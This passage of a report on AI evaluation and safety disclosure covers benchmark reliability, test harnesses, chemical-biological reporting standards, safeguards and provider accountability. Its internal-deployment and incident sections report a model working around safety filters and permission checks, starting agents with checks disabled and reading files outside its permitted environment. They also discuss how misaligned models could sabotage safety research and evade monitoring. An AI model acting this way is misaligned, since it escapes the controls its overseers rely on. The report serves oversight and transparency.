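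GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it failed on much the same questions every time. Repetition alone therefore explains little of its drop to 92.4%, which happened mainly because missing one question in a family fails the whole family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

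Fixed failures mostly didn't belong to recognisable kinds of request, which makes them harder to manage. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. This weakens the case for sending difficult kinds of request to a person, because a model can handle a kind of request well and still fail on one version of it. Repeating identical questions won't reveal this, so a provider should also report results for reworded questions.

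The 86% figure is not an estimate of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, and few uses require 16 perfect answers. Individual people were right 91% of the time on the original questions, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but Kelly and colleagues tested only the models on the variants and on repeats. The differences between models and between scoring methods are better evidence than the 86% figure.

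Some of those differences depend on choices that a provider would also have to make:

- Effort: at its low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 3 points on single tries but 18 on whole families. A provider that tests at the highest setting and sells a cheaper one by default should publish both results.
- Refusals: Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as correct would raise its whole-family score from 63% to 67%.
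- Type of question: the nine best models got 83% to 97% of the text-only families entirely right, against 64% to 89% of those with images. The phone company may not care about images until customers start sending photographs of their bills.

Consistency figures also need margins of error, which can be wide. The margin for GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is 4.3 points either way, because the figure is based on 136 families rather than 544 separate questions.

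### The same model in two setups

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on its *Results* page. The test is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

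The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the previous version. At its maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapted one. Across effort settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and never fell below 96.7% with the adapted one.

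OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

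ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. OpenAI recommends its own settings because they match those in its products. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable for a customer who will use those settings. The standard harness is better for comparing providers, although it may disadvantage models trained to work differently. The phone company should look for scores from the setup closest to its own chat window.

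A score can mislead readers when it is reported without its test setup. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the sentence announcing a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mention the harness. ARC Prize published a much lower result on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to that result. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would have been comparing two harnesses as well as two models. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. ARC Prize promised to label both kinds of result on its leaderboard, but its results page gives one figure per model and does not name the harness.

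### Questions the model may have seen

If test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, the score partly measures memorization. A margin of error does not account for this, because a larger test with the same leak would shrink the margin without correcting the score.

Testers guard against leakage by keeping questions hidden. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports the best scores for its earlier puzzle tests only on sets that it does not publish. Kelly and colleagues have published 112 of their questions and withheld the other 432. They work for Google, which is itself a provider, so its competitors have to trust it to keep the withheld questions away from its own models. There is no sign that Google has failed to do so, and OpenAI's models took the top two places. Still, a disclosure should name whoever holds the hidden questions.

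Small changes to familiar questions can also expose memorisation. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had either accepted a false premise or missed a detail the researchers had changed in a well-known puzzle and answered the original version. Some of these models would have looked competent on a test made up only of well-known puzzles.

Only the provider can search its training data for copies of the test questions. It should report how it searched, when the questions became public, when its training data ends, and how the model does on newer or hidden questions. None of this fully rules out leakage, since a search for matching text can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

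### Evaluation Cards

Most published scores come with few of these facts. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a website they built that collects results from many sources and flags missing information. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work, and designed a schema, a fixed structure for recording results. The schema combines information about the benchmark (its purpose, data, scoring and limits), the run (who ran it, with what settings and what result) and the model. Software fills in most of it from existing databases, so providers don't have to complete another form.

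Each score gets an address with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a subset of it and the metric. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH. The address shows that this is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH, in an index by the company Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score might have a different address and not be comparable.

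The website then gives readers four signals:

- reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings for repeating the run, namely the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus a plan and limits for tests of agents
- completeness: how much of a 28-field record about the benchmark contains information
- provenance: whether the provider or somebody else reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries
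- comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than five points, and which settings differ

By June 2026, the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings. In 180 cases where a provider and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the providers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% on average.

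For 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In slightly over half of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than five points. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these disagreements may not be real, because the software that matches names across databases identified benchmarks correctly only 77% of the time in a check of 200, and so may sometimes have compared different tests. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for random variation.

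The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three fields out of 28. The low score partly reflects how the website gets its information. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database that supplies most of the descriptions. Among GPT-5's benchmarks, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark that its creators documented well in a paper can therefore still score low if nobody has made a card from that paper.

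A high score needs just as much caution. Reuel and colleagues warn that completeness measures how fully an evaluation is documented, not how rigorous it is, and that developers might present a high score as evidence of quality. A provider could fill in all 28 fields for a badly designed test. For this reason, the website gives no grades or pass marks. Information about leakage doesn't count towards the score because the schema has no separate field for it, though the researchers plan to add one.

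Evaluation Cards are most useful for finding out what to ask a provider. If the phone company saw that a provider had not stated the temperature setting used in a test, it could ask for that setting before signing a contract. The company would still have to judge whether the test resembled its customers' requests.

### From a benchmark to real use

Benchmarks usually have clear tasks and known answers. ARC-AGI-3's games, for example, have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In actual use, the task may be unclear. If a phone company's customer writes, "My father has died, what happens to his phone?", the model first has to work out whether to cancel the plan, transfer the number or ask another question.

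GPT-6.2 Astra has the best scores in *Humanity's First Exam* and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but Mowshowitz describes this problem with it. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. User reactions in a blog post are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the model's release that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

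Accuracy scores also treat all mistakes alike, though some are much easier to catch. Kelly and colleagues found that 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A customer will notice if an assistant replies with nonsense, but might not notice until the next bill that it cancelled the wrong one of two similar lines. It would help if the model expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so it is unclear whether the hedging was a useful warning. A provider could publish how often its model hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.

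Time and cost affect whether a model is worth using. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, but readers learn more from the scores and times together than from the scores alone. Someone at the phone company would also have to check the assistant's work, and scores for a model tested alone don't include that person's time.

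Evidence from real use would be more informative than another benchmark. A provider could report how many requests its business customers' assistants completed without human help and how many of those the businesses later had to reverse, along with the period and the number and kinds of businesses. It would have to explain how it chose the businesses, since those with successful assistants are likely to be the most willing to take part. For cancellations, the most useful figure might be the share of requests that customers didn't have to raise again, which the phone company could measure in a small trial of its own. The provider can't calculate this share without the phone company's records.

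## What should a provider report about safety?

A provider that reports a safety test also has to explain why the result made it acceptable to release the model. The explanation should cover, in order, the harm the provider considered, the test, the threshold, the result, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. The table shows these steps for one case, with invented figures. The harm is that the phone company's assistant gives a customer's home address to somebody else.

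| Step | What the provider reports |
|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger poses as a customer and gets that customer's address |
| Test | Testers make 3,000 attempts, using only facts a stranger could know |
| Threshold | Fixed before testing: above 0.5%, the model needs extra safeguards |
| Result | 90 attempts succeed against the model alone (3%) |
| Safeguards | A filter hides addresses until the customer enters a PIN; 3,000 new attempts all fail |
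| Remaining risk | Up to 0.1% of attempts might still succeed, or two a month if strangers try 2,000 times |
| Decision | The head of safety approves release, provided that the filter stays on |

The 0.1% figure allows for luck, because if leaks occurred in 0.1% of attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts would still find none about one time in twenty. The figure also holds only if the testers were as inventive as strangers would be in real use, so the provider should say who the testers were and how long they tried.

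If the provider published only the final test, the phone company wouldn't know that the model alone leaks addresses 3% of the time, and might switch the filter off to save money. If the provider chose its threshold after seeing the results, it could pick one the model would pass.

Tests for the most severe risks measure the harm much less directly. Providers can't let people try to make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so they test related knowledge and skills instead. Readers then need to know how much they can infer about a real attack from a score on such a test.

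### The STREAM criteria

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (3 criteria): what the test measures, and who might misuse that capability and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; an example question and answer
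- construction and grading (9): the number of questions; their format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an AI grader, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone compared its marks with another grader's
- elicitation, or how the testers drew out the model's abilities (3): the exact version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and other techniques
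- performance (3): a representative score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions
- baseline (5): if people took the test too, who they were, how they scored and under what conditions they worked; if not, why not, and what other comparison the provider offers
- interpretation (5): the overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what finding would have disproved it; forecasts for later models; how long staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreement about them

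Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a test with one kind of grader. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting the whole criterion.

A provider should report which scores would indicate danger. An entry such as "The model scored 55% on laboratory troubleshooting, below our level of concern" is inadequate because readers can't tell what that level is, why the provider chose it, or when. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample of a good entry, an imaginary provider registers a threshold of 60% with an outside body before the test. The provider explains that science undergraduates score 60% and that the multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only slight evidence of danger and leads to more tests. The provider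 also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that would probably be irrelevant to most misuse.

Failing an easy test can show that a model lacks a capability, but passing it doesn't establish that the model has it. Once models do better than the human comparison group, the provider needs a harder test to determine whether they have the capability.

McCaslin and colleagues also want providers to test models both with and without safeguards, and to name any AI grader. A model may score badly because its safeguards made it refuse, and such a score shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. AI graders can also favour models from their own family.

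A provider can satisfy STREAM without publishing dangerous details. It can black out parts of an example question, or show sensitive material to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

Like the completeness score in Evaluation Cards, STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. It also doesn't yet fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. Its criteria thoroughly cover everything from the harm to the test result, but they require little information about how well safeguards hold or why the company decided to release the model.

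### What three companies left out in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM, which all three helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out before STREAM. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

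There were seven criteria that no company met even partly. None gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation methods or a concrete finding that would have disproved its conclusions. The last omission matters most for the chain of reasoning, because a reader can't tell whether any result would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Some omissions also hid how capable a model was. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

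OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version, published after OpenAI's report, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a biology model, includes a "multi-select" virology test, which suggests that OpenAI has moved to the harder kind of question.

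Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple recall or detailed planning. One heavily redacted question would have helped while revealing little.

### Biology in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

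In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, like Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The summary includes the harm, the result, the safeguards and the decision, but the argument about CB-2 depends on an earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic acknowledged was uncertain.

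In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Teams worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited literature of little relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes.

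This evidence is closer to real research than a multiple-choice test is, and Anthropic reports results both for and against its conclusion. But participants' opinions about what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group without the model. The feasibility scores seem more informative, because a model that replaced rare experts ought to produce plans that experts consider workable.

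Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but says readers need to know what result would have crossed the threshold. He worries that each model will look only slightly better than the last and that these tests may not catch a sudden change in advance. If Anthropic compares every model with its predecessor, a series of small steps could take its models past CB-2 without any single comparison looking alarming. A threshold fixed beforehand would make the crossing harder to miss.

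A single score may be a poor basis for judging whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. CB-2 concerns the judgement of rare experts, which no one score captures, and a test can stop being informative before the capability becomes dangerous. For example, in Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy for models and used simulated people as targets. These reasons are plausible, but readers can assess them only because Anthropic disclosed that the score had reached the range. For CB-2, Anthropic could likewise name in advance a set of results that would count as crossing the threshold, and explain its reasons if it later judges otherwise.

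Readers also need to know when a threshold changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in cards from before and after the change.

OpenAI rates biological capability as High or Critical. In the 2025 version of its framework, High meant giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical meant helping with dangerous new threats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the tests behind each level, threat modelling and safeguards in separate parts, which makes each easy to find.

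OpenAI also says which tests matter less to its safety assessment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which the company calls exploratory. The test asks a model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and it uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. STREAM requires a provider to state what score would indicate danger for the tests that decide between High and Critical, but not for tests that it clearly says aren't central to its safety assessment.

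Unlike the other two, Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results. It gave no human scores, however, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Google has released newer models since, so the report is evidence of the company's practice in 2025, not of its current practice.

### Safeguards and how well they hold

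A model that has reached a threshold may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safety of releasing Fable to everyone therefore depends heavily on its safeguards, and a capability test of Mythos can't show how well they work.

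A provider should report how each layer of protection performs, because one layer can hide a weakness in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of the model: one with no biological safeguards, others with the external filters off, and others with all safeguards on. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of hazardous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With full safeguards, every version had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

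SecureBio also published the dates on which it received access (26 October) and delivered its final report (13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model). Such dates help readers judge whether a company had time to act on problems the evaluator found.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals, while continuing to bar riskier work in fields such as virology. A provider should publish how often its safeguards stop hazardous requests and how often they stop harmless ones, since it can improve either figure by letting the other get worse. It should also date its descriptions of safeguards, because after the August change, "the same safeguards as Fable 5" could mean the original version or the looser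 one.

### Models at work inside the company

A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concerns models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. The four researchers behind the proposal include publicly available models when staff use them for this work. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor. The researchers suggest four categories of disclosure:

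| Category | What to disclose | Risk of disclosing it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing | Reveals strategy and may encourage rivals to race | Tell regulators first and publish later; give rounded or summary figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work unsteered; how much of their work people review | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish a general summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
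| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misalignment | Could help attackers, or the models, to evade safeguards | Describe training methods publicly and share sensitive details over secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour; policy reviews | Exposes weak procedures, which may discourage companies from looking for them | Allow confidential reviews and publish a summary |

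One proposal sets four priorities for companies unwilling to disclose everything: the worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The last seems especially useful because a drop in that share, say from 90% in March to 40% in September, could reveal weakening oversight and would call for an explanation.

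They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because companies keep using models internally between releases. A company would report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever came first. If little had changed, it could mostly reaffirm its previous assessment. They acknowledge that "significant change" needs a clearer definition and that companies might rush their reports if such changes were frequent.

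The remedies address companies' concerns about trade secrets better than their concerns about embarrassment. A summary can leave out a working method, but a regulator who learns the details of poor oversight will still object to it. The proposal concedes this, yet argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports would leave a written record. This seems optimistic, since a false statement does a company little harm unless someone can discover that it is false. The proposal does note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

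Companies already disclose some information about their internal use of models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment. Anthropic's August risk report covers unreleased models, the review before internal use, and the monitoring of that use. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that monitors caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. The percentage would be more informative alongside the total number of monitored responses, since 0.01% of ten million responses would be 1,000 cases.

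### Everyday harms

Much of the discussion of safety is about catastrophic risks, but most people are more likely to experience smaller harms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover unintended errors, such as false medical information, and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm, as well as deliberate misuse and theft of models or data.

Recent system cards cover some of these subjects. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on child safety, responses to suicide and eating disorders, political even-handedness, and social bias. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has sections on health, mental health, users under 18, and false statements.

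A provider should report safety results separately for each type of harm, because results on one don't show how the model does on another. Anthropic reports that in long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A single combined safety score could have stayed the same despite those declines.

Anthropic compares these results with those of earlier models, which shows the direction of change but not whether the current level is acceptable. Several slight declines in a row could add up to a serious one. A provider should therefore set thresholds for everyday harms too. These can be relative. For a rare and minor error, the provider might promise to investigate if the rate doubled.

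How a provider scores bias can also affect the conclusion. Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might describe an old customer and a young one in a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't work the phone. When the description gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other descriptions reveal the answer, so a model can't do well by always declining to choose. A provider should report scores for the two kinds of question separately, and whether the model's mistakes tend to follow the stereotype.

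Providers need several kinds of evidence to show that they protect privacy. A model might repeat personal details from its training data, help a user find somebody's home, or pass one customer's details to another, and a good result on a test for one of these problems doesn't rule out the others. No test of the model can assess how the provider stores conversations. The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, but none of its headings is specifically about privacy.

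Test conditions matter as much for safety as for accuracy. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to each conversation. The phone company writes its own instructions for its assistant, so it shouldn't assume it will get the better results. It needs the figures for the model without Anthropic's instructions, and enough detail about those instructions to write similar ones.

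### Keeping the record current after release

A system card describes a model at launch, but the provider may change the model's safeguards later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks such changes with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. SecureBio ran them repeatedly on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most models' results changed little, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

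Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Providers could do the same for their own claims. For example, a reported address-leak rate for the phone company's assistant might be valid only for a named model version with the PIN filter on. The online version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a change log, a natural place to record when such a claim lapses.

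Providers should report incidents because they test the assumptions behind a safety claim. In August 2026, after disclosures about models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It repeated the new rating and the reason for it in the card for Mythos 5.1. The card also reports that the model read files outside its permitted environment during external testing, even though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

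An incident can also change a provider's view of who might cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, however, concerns people with only a basic technical background. A later card should explain whether the case changed the company's view of likely attackers, although the case doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong.

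For each serious incident, a provider should report what kind of harm occurred or nearly occurred, which model and safeguards were involved, which published claim the incident affects, and what the provider changed. It can do this without describing the method used to cause the harm. It should also state how much use it monitored, because a provider that monitors more will usually find more incidents, and the count alone would make it look worse than one that monitored very little.

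## What should a provider report about who is accountable?

A system card can show that a model passed a safety test without showing who decided that passing was enough, or what the company would have done if the model had failed. To be accountable in its disclosures, a provider has to name its decision-makers, make commitments specific enough that a breach would be clear, and record any changes to those commitments. It also has to give staff and customers a way to complain, and state the consequences it accepts if it breaks a commitment.

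For severe risks, most of this information belongs in a safety framework, the provider's standing public policy on how it will test for such risks and respond when a model crosses a threshold. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now build on them.

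### Commitments that a provider could break

A framework should make clear who can approve a release, who can overrule that decision and who only gives advice. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides (with or without the group's involvement), and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Readers can see who holds the power, though they may think the leadership has too much of it. Google DeepMind became less clear in the same year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company replaced the names of three internal councils with the words "appropriate governance function".

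Anthropic's first policy shows how a specific commitment can make a lapse visible. It required the company to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its version history that the latest round had finished three days late. If the company had promised only to test "regularly", it would have had no lapse to disclose. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk. But the company was also free to loosen the commitment, and its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

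The stated consequences also need to be firm. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide whether the condition applies and whether to act on it. California can also impose consequences from outside by fining a large developer that violates its own framework.

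Employees are often the only people who can see that a company has broken a commitment. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about the officer in charge of the policy. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and it published the updated policy in March. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on encouraging staff to speak up.

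These channels won't help a phone company customer who loses their number when the assistant cancels the wrong line. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a provider should publish a separate procedure for everyday harms that states who handles complaints and how quickly. It should also report how many complaints it received and upheld. The phone company should specify in its contract with the provider which of them must correct such a mistake.

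### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but not kept it. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

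Each criterion received one of seven scores from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and the wording "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. They read only the frameworks and gave no credit for practices described in system cards or research papers.

| Provider | Overall | Governance | Transparency |
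|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 72% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 53% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 72% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 58% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 37% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 37% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 28% |

The transparency score covers what a company commits to report about its risks, how fully it describes its governance, and what it shares with other companies and governments. It makes up 5% of the governance score and about 1% of the total, so Amazon could score 67% on transparency but only 18% overall. Most companies scored higher on transparency than overall, as they were more willing to describe their governance than to commit to strong governance.

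The largest gaps are in information an outsider would need to judge a decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Seven companies did not mention internal audit of their AI risk management, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of such risks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Measures against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%.

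Several companies also tied their standards to what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. If two companies have such clauses, each can cite the other as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

The median overall score of 18% is hard to interpret because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that the industry has not yet reached. They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. This is a more useful comparison because some company has already put each of those provisions in writing. However, writing them down may be easy for a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

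A high score also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores go out of date quickly, and at least six of the twelve companies have since issued new versions. Stelling and colleagues saw some commitments weaken during their study, and pointed out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning or lowering its standards.

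### How much of a revision goes unannounced

To measure this problem, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them, including newly added ones.

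A commitment, in this study, is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording with the same force does not count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about each material change, and sorted the changes into three classes:

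- announced: the account makes clear what changed and in which direction. Meta listed in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- partially announced: the account names the commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".
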